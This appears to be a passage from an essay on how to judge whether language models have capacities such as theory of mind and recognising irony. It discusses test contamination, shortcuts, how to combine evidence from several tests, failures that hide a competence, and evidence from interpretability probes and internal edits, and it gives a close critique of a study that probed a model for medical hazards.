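New test cases help only until models are trained on them. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) warn in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that companies keep updating their models on new test questions, which can make a model look more sophisticated even though its underlying computations are the same.

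New test cases can also share a flaw with the training data. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) describes an image classifier that recognised horses by a watermark found on every horse picture in its training set. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the classifier passed. Van Duijn and colleagues report a similar case, in which models trained on taxi rides in Manhattan predicted the next turn almost perfectly. The models' performance collapsed when researchers introduced valid but unlikely detours, and the street map implied by their predictions was full of impossible streets and flyovers.

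Changing the surface of a task can expose such shortcuts. In one experiment that van Duijn and colleagues describe, GPT-4 decoded the same simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was probable, but only 13% of the time when it was improbable. Newer reasoning models do much better, but the probability of the answer still affects them. Researchers can also make a change that should reverse the answer. If Maxi watches someone move his chocolate, he knows where it is, yet models sometimes answer as if he had a false belief because the story resembles a false-belief story. The paired-passage test uses both kinds of change, but researchers can remove only the cues they have thought of.

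Testing whether a model uses a capacity unprompted rules out the kind of help that SimpleToM's reminders gave, but failures are harder to interpret. A model that left the irony out of a fifty-word blurb might have missed it or omitted it to avoid spoiling the story. The one-line summary of the union newsletter is a better test, because a summary that misses the irony is wrong.

A reader who has understood the newsletter can not only label it ironic but also predict that Mr Harrow will be annoyed if he sees it and that the editor won't invite him to the union's Christmas party. A model that gets all of these right is unlikely to have a separate trick for each. It is less clear what inconsistent answers show. "The Reversal Curse" reports that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail to infer that B is A, so a model may be able to name a celebrity's parent but not name the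 celebrity when given the parent. When the facts are in the prompt, models reverse them easily. The problem therefore seems to lie in how models store facts rather than in whether they grasp the relation.

Some evidence for theory of mind also comes from inside models. Researchers gave false-belief stories to two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, and trained probes on their internal states. According to van Duijn and colleagues, the probes could separately read what the character believed and what was true. That makes it less likely that the models' internal states don't distinguish the two, though a powerful enough probe can learn to solve the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. The researchers then shifted the internal states in the direction the probes had found, which changed the models' performance on theory-of-mind tasks, including tasks the probes had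 not been trained on.

The clearest case of this kind is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, but a probe could recover the position of every piece from its internal state. When the researchers edited that state, for example to change a piece's colour, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. The first probes were complex enough that they might have computed the board themselves instead of reading it from the model's state. A later study found that a simple probe was enough if it labelled the squares "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

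The word "predicted" in the last row of the table matters because damaging almost any part of a model will change what it does. The edit should produce the change the researcher expected and leave unrelated behaviour alone. Van Duijn and colleagues consider this the strongest kind of evidence for claims about a model's cognition, but say it is scarce. Gathering it requires access to the model's parameters, so most of it comes from small models and narrow tasks. Companies can run such experiments on their leading models, but outsiders have trouble checking the results.

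### When several tests count as one

The likelihood ratios of several tests can be multiplied only if, once we know whether a model has the capacity, its result on one test doesn't help predict its result on another. If a second test met this condition and had the same pass probabilities as the first, a model that passed both would have a combined ratio of 8 × 8 = 64, and the estimate would rise from 30% to about 96%.

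This is right only if the two results are independent, both among models with the capacity and among models without it. Suppose the 70 models that passed the first test without the capacity all used the same shortcut, and the shortcut also works on the second test. All 70 will pass again. Even if the 240 capable models that passed the first test all pass again too, the estimate stays at 77%.

The correct ratio for the second test takes the first result into account. Write E₁ and E₂ for passing the two tests and C for having the capacity:

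ratio for the second test = P(E₂ | E₁, C) / P(E₂ | E₁, not C)

With a shared shortcut, both probabilities can be close to 1, and so is the ratio.

In the Mr Harrow example, a model's shortcut might be to assume that friends mean their praise and enemies don't. A researcher could write 100 passages about landlords, 100 about factory owners and 100 about headmasters, and a model using this shortcut might do well on all 300. A smaller test that included sincerely grateful enemies would be more informative. If 192 of the 240 capable models passed it but only 7 of the 70 shortcut users did, the estimate would rise to 96%.

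Failures can share a cause too. If a model fails ten tests because it can't follow the instructions on the answer sheet, the ten failures should count as roughly one result.

### Failures that hide a competence

With the original numbers, 60 models with the capacity fail the test and so do 630 without it, so failing lowers the estimate from 30% to about 9%. This assumes that only a fifth of the models with the capacity fail. If an awkward format makes 60% of them fail, then 180 of the 810 failures come from models with the capacity, and failing lowers the estimate only to 22%.

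Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers who test language models often assume that a failure always shows a lack of competence, when something incidental to the task may have caused it. They call this assumption "auxiliary oversight" and count it as a form of anthropocentric bias, because researchers routinely look for such causes when people fail.

One example concerns sentences with nested clauses, in which the reader has to match a verb to a distant subject. An early study found that people did better than models, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no examples. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

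It can be hard to decide which demands of a test are incidental to the capacity being tested. Language models did well on letter puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" (MNQ), but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. One group took this as a sign that models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Another group replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, and that models count badly without a program to help them. Millière and Rathkopf side with the reply. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the alphabet. Hu and colleagues similarly worry that a cleverly altered story in a theory-of-mind test may test general reasoning more than the ability to track beliefs.

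A model can also fail a test because of the format of the answer. Van Duijn and colleagues note that a model without training to follow instructions may be unable to reply in the form a false-belief test requires, yet still give the right ending a higher probability than the wrong one. They also note that tokenisation, the splitting of text into tokens, can affect a score. In a literary text, for example, a model that is good at recognising insults could miss one spelled out in the first letters of successive lines, because it receives the text as tokens rather than individual letters.

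Some models fail because they can't do enough processing before they answer. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before answering. It had to fill in what was too big in a passage about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and had to buy larger jars. After a few rounds of processing it favoured "jars", and after more rounds it correctly favoured "glow sticks". The prompt stayed the same and gave no hint. Limits on the length of a written answer can also cause failures in models that reason in words.

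A model can also have a capacity that its answers don't show. In experiments on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, small networks learned a general method but kept getting new sums wrong. Answers they had memorised earlier interfered with the method, and performance improved once further training removed those answers.

Something other than a missing capacity may explain a model's failure, as with the miscounted letters in "strawberry". A researcher can test this by removing the suspected obstacle and seeing whether the score rises. The change shouldn't complete part of the task, as SimpleToM's reminders did. Giving the model more room to write or a different answer format meets this condition fairly easily. Adding a few worked examples is more doubtful, since they can reveal which type of answer is usually right.

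### Human behaviour or human computation

Hu and colleagues think that people disagree about whether models have theory of mind partly because some are asking whether a model gives the same answers as people, while others are asking whether it computes those answers in the same way. A table of stored multiplication results, for example, might give the same answers as people without working them out the way people usually do.

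Hu and colleagues suggest that most evidence for theory of mind in models comes from matching people's answers, while most evidence against it comes from altered stories designed to reveal how the model got its answers. Both sets of results could be correct. They recommend paying more attention to how models compute their answers, and use the mirror test to show what can go wrong otherwise. In that test, an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection, and touching its own forehead counts as recognising itself. An engineer could build a robot that passes without recognising itself, simply by making it raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot.

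The robot example is a good reason to distrust a single test, but it doesn't show that a capacity has to work the way it does in humans. The robot's problem is that its rule is too narrow. It would also touch its forehead if it saw a red dot on another robot, or if someone put the dot on its knee. More behavioural tests would reveal this without anyone looking at its program.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model lacks real competence because its method differs from ours, however well it performs. Millière and Rathkopf call this "mechanistic chauvinism". They accept that research has to begin with human capacities, since those are the examples we know best, but think these should guide the search rather than set the conditions for success. For theory of mind, psychologists still disagree about what method humans use.

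A language model has a capacity if its method is general, even if it doesn't reason as people do. A psychologist who wants to use the model to study human reasoning does need it to reason as people do.

### A probe for medical hazards

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily evidence from a model's internal states can mislead. The researchers gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small general-purpose model, 400 short patient messages and case notes and asked it whether each contained a hazard that called for action. Physicians had judged 144 of the cases hazardous and 256 benign. The model caught 65 of the hazards (45.1%) and raised false alarms on 40 benign cases. A probe of its internal states separated the two groups with an AUROC of 98.2%. The researchers subtract the 45.1% from the 98.2% and report a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model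 knows and what it does.

The two figures measure different things. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen hazardous case higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing would give 50%. Calculating AUROC doesn't require choosing a score above which a case is flagged as hazardous.

The 45.1% is the model's sensitivity, the share of hazards it flagged, which depends on the threshold for flagging a case. A system that flags every case has a sensitivity of 100%. Even a probe with a perfect AUROC would miss most hazards if it flagged only cases with very high scores. AUROC measures how well the probe ranks hazards above non-hazards across all thresholds, so the difference between it and sensitivity means little.

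A fairer comparison uses the same measure for the probe and the model. For a system that only answers yes or no, AUROC is the average of its sensitivity and its specificity, which is the share of benign cases it correctly leaves alone. The model's sensitivity was 45.1% and its specificity was 84.4%, so its AUROC was about 65%. On this measure, the gap between the probe and the model is about 33 points instead of 53. The probe was right on 96% of cases and the model on 70%, a 26-point gap in accuracy.

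The scoring method also lowered the model's measured sensitivity. The researchers' program searched each reply for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed equivalent advice, such as contacting the patient's healthcare provider. The researchers report that a better list of phrases raised sensitivity from 45.1% to 72.9%. Replies to some hazards were also unlikely to contain the listed phrases, since 21 of the hazards were privacy problems, which do not usually require advice such as "call 911".

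The probe's score may also partly reflect where the cases came from. A physician wrote 200 of them for the study, and the other 200 were real messages. The written cases included 132 of the 144 hazards, while the real messages included 188 of the 256 benign cases. A probe that detected only a case's source would therefore have an AUROC of about 83%. The actual probe did better, so it must have detected something more, but the paper doesn't report how well it did within each source.

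The probe's AUROC was already 96% at the earliest layer, where the model has done little processing. Its input was an average over all the words in the case, so at that layer it may have done little more than classify cases by their vocabulary. In Kwon's birdhouse study, by contrast, the probe was much more accurate at later layers than at an early one.

The researchers also tried to use the model's internal states to correct its mistakes. The most successful method was steering the model with a pattern computed from the difference between its internal states on hazards it had caught and on hazards it had missed. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of the 79 misses but made the model miss 4 of the 65 hazards it had caught. At a tenth of that strength, it did no better than a random pattern. The paper doesn't report whether steering also raised more false alarms on benign cases, so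 the model may have missed fewer hazards because it flagged more cases of every kind.

Another method found 3,695 internal features associated with hazards. Setting the top 20 to the levels typical of caught hazards didn't change the verdict on any of the 144. The model may therefore contain information about hazards that doesn't affect its answers. But the tool that identified the features was trained on only these 400 cases, so it may have picked the wrong ones.

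Basu and colleagues show that a simple classifier can sort these cases using the model's internal states. They conclude that the model has near-perfect knowledge of the hazards and fails to act on it. But the classifier learned from the physicians' labels, which the model never saw, so it remains unclear how much the model itself had recognised.

### Tacit knowledge

Budding takes her account of when an internal state amounts to knowledge from the philosopher Martin Davies. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if someone with access to its program or database can read the rule there. A system merely conforms to a rule if its answers happen to fit it. Tacit knowledge falls between the two. Nobody can read the rule directly, but a single structure inside the system, which Davies called a causal common factor, is responsible for all the answers that fall under the rule.

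Suppose two networks both answer "Paris" to ten questions about where the Eiffel Tower is. One has memorised ten separate answers, while the other relies on one internal structure for all ten. An intervention can distinguish the two networks. Changing the shared structure should change all ten answers, while changing one memorised answer should not affect the other nine.

Davies doubted that neural networks could have tacit knowledge. A network's internal pattern for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so he thought there was no shared property to start the same process each time. Budding replies that in modern language models, words with similar meanings have similar patterns, and that this similarity is enough if the model then processes them in the same way.

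Budding's main evidence is an experiment on GPT-J, an early language model. Researchers found a place in its middle layers that seemed to store facts, and edited one fact so that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome. The model still answered Rome when they reworded the question, and its answers about other things mostly stayed the same. Budding calls this preliminary evidence that some models have tacit knowledge of facts. She also notes that the edits sometimes failed to spread or affected unrelated answers, and that a later study found edits in other places worked about as well. The original method may therefore not have shown where the model stores the fact.

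For authorial intention, the equivalent would be a state in the model that tracks whether an author means what they say. Changing that state should make the model read the newsletter's praise of Mr Harrow as sincere, both when it is asked directly and when it writes a summary. The change should not affect the model's answer about when the rent is due. This would be a more demanding result than changing where the model places the Eiffel Tower, because the state would have to respond to irony in stories that have almost nothing else in common.

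Even that result would leave a rival explanation, because a shortcut can also be a causal common factor. In the horse classifier, whatever detected the watermark presumably produced all the correct answers about horses, and switching it off would have changed them all. An intervention can show that one structure produces the answers, but researchers need more test cases, such as a horse without a watermark, to find out what that structure responds to.

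### Does internal evidence need behaviour?

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) makes a similar point about beliefs. Researchers often look for an internal state that does what a belief should do, which means that it is usually accurate, fits with other such states, appears across many topics and influences the model's output. If they find one, they conclude that the model has beliefs.

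Friedman and Duede object that other states could meet the conditions too. One is acceptance, which means treating a claim as true for the purpose of acting, whether or not you believe it. A barrister might accept in court that her client is innocent while privately doubting it. Her acceptance guides what she says and fits with her other claims, so a probe for "true" would probably respond to it as it does to belief. Distinguishing the two requires seeing whether her behaviour changes with the setting and the stakes, as acceptance does, or with the evidence, as belief does.

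Some probes have also tracked something narrower than their labels suggest. Friedman and Duede describe one that seemed to detect whether a model represented a statement as true, but it had been trained only on affirmative sentences and failed on negated ones. Later probes overcame much of this problem, but only after researchers thought to test negation.

They therefore want researchers to start with "severe" tests of behaviour in many settings. A system that lacked the capacity being tested would almost certainly fail a severe test. In the calculation above, this means bringing the 0.1 as close to zero as possible. Borrowing a comparison from neuroscience, they say that someone who studied only an ostrich feather would be unlikely to discover flight.

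The disagreement with Budding is mostly about where to start. Friedman and Duede are writing about beliefs, desires and intentions, not capacities, and they think research on models' internal workings can still be valuable. Budding, in turn, relies on behaviour whenever she judges whether an edit worked. Friedman and Duede seem right that behaviour comes first, because without it nobody would know whether an internal state tracks horses or watermarks.

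Tests of behaviour cover a limited number of settings, and Friedman and Duede accept that success in one doesn't guarantee success in another. Evidence about a model's internal states can help. If the same state causes the model's verdicts on newsletters, toasts and novels, that is some reason to expect the model to succeed on letters, which nobody has tested. If the model uses a separate state for each, there is less reason to expect this.

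### What should settle a case

Suppose a critic and a defender disagree about whether a model can tell if praise in a short passage is sincere. Before testing the model, they should agree on the range of passages, find out how well people do on them, and write down the shortcuts the critic suspects the model might use.

The critic should accept that the model can recognize irony if it does about as well as people on new passages, does so again on a second batch written to defeat the suspected shortcuts, and gets the irony right in summaries when nobody has mentioned irony. The objection that the model has only textbook knowledge would then no longer apply. She could still make the separate claims that the model doesn't experience irony or doesn't read as people do.

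The defender should accept that the model lacks the capacity if it keeps failing where people succeed, in several formats and with plenty of room to reason, and if a shortcut predicts its mistakes. For example, the model might call all praise from union members ironic, even a sincere thank-you letter from a member whose mother's funeral Mr Harrow had paid for. That shortcut would explain the model's successes as well as its failures. The defender shouldn't be swayed by an excellent essay on irony, or by a single prompt that happens to produce a good score after many others were tried.

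Some results will be mixed. If a model recognises irony when asked about it but misses it when summarising a text, both sides should report both findings. Such a model might help a student who wants to know what a poem means. It would be a poor choice for sorting a landlord's mail into complaints and compliments, because nobody would ask it whether each letter was sincere.

Neither side should insist on internal evidence when the behaviour is clear, but such evidence should count when a shortcut and the capacity would produce the same answers on every test anyone has managed to write. If changing an internal state that tracks the author's attitude reverses the model's readings across very different texts, the critic should become less confident that a shortcut explains them. But if the only state that affects the readings tracks the word "newsletter", the defender should give up the claim,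 even if the model's score was perfect.
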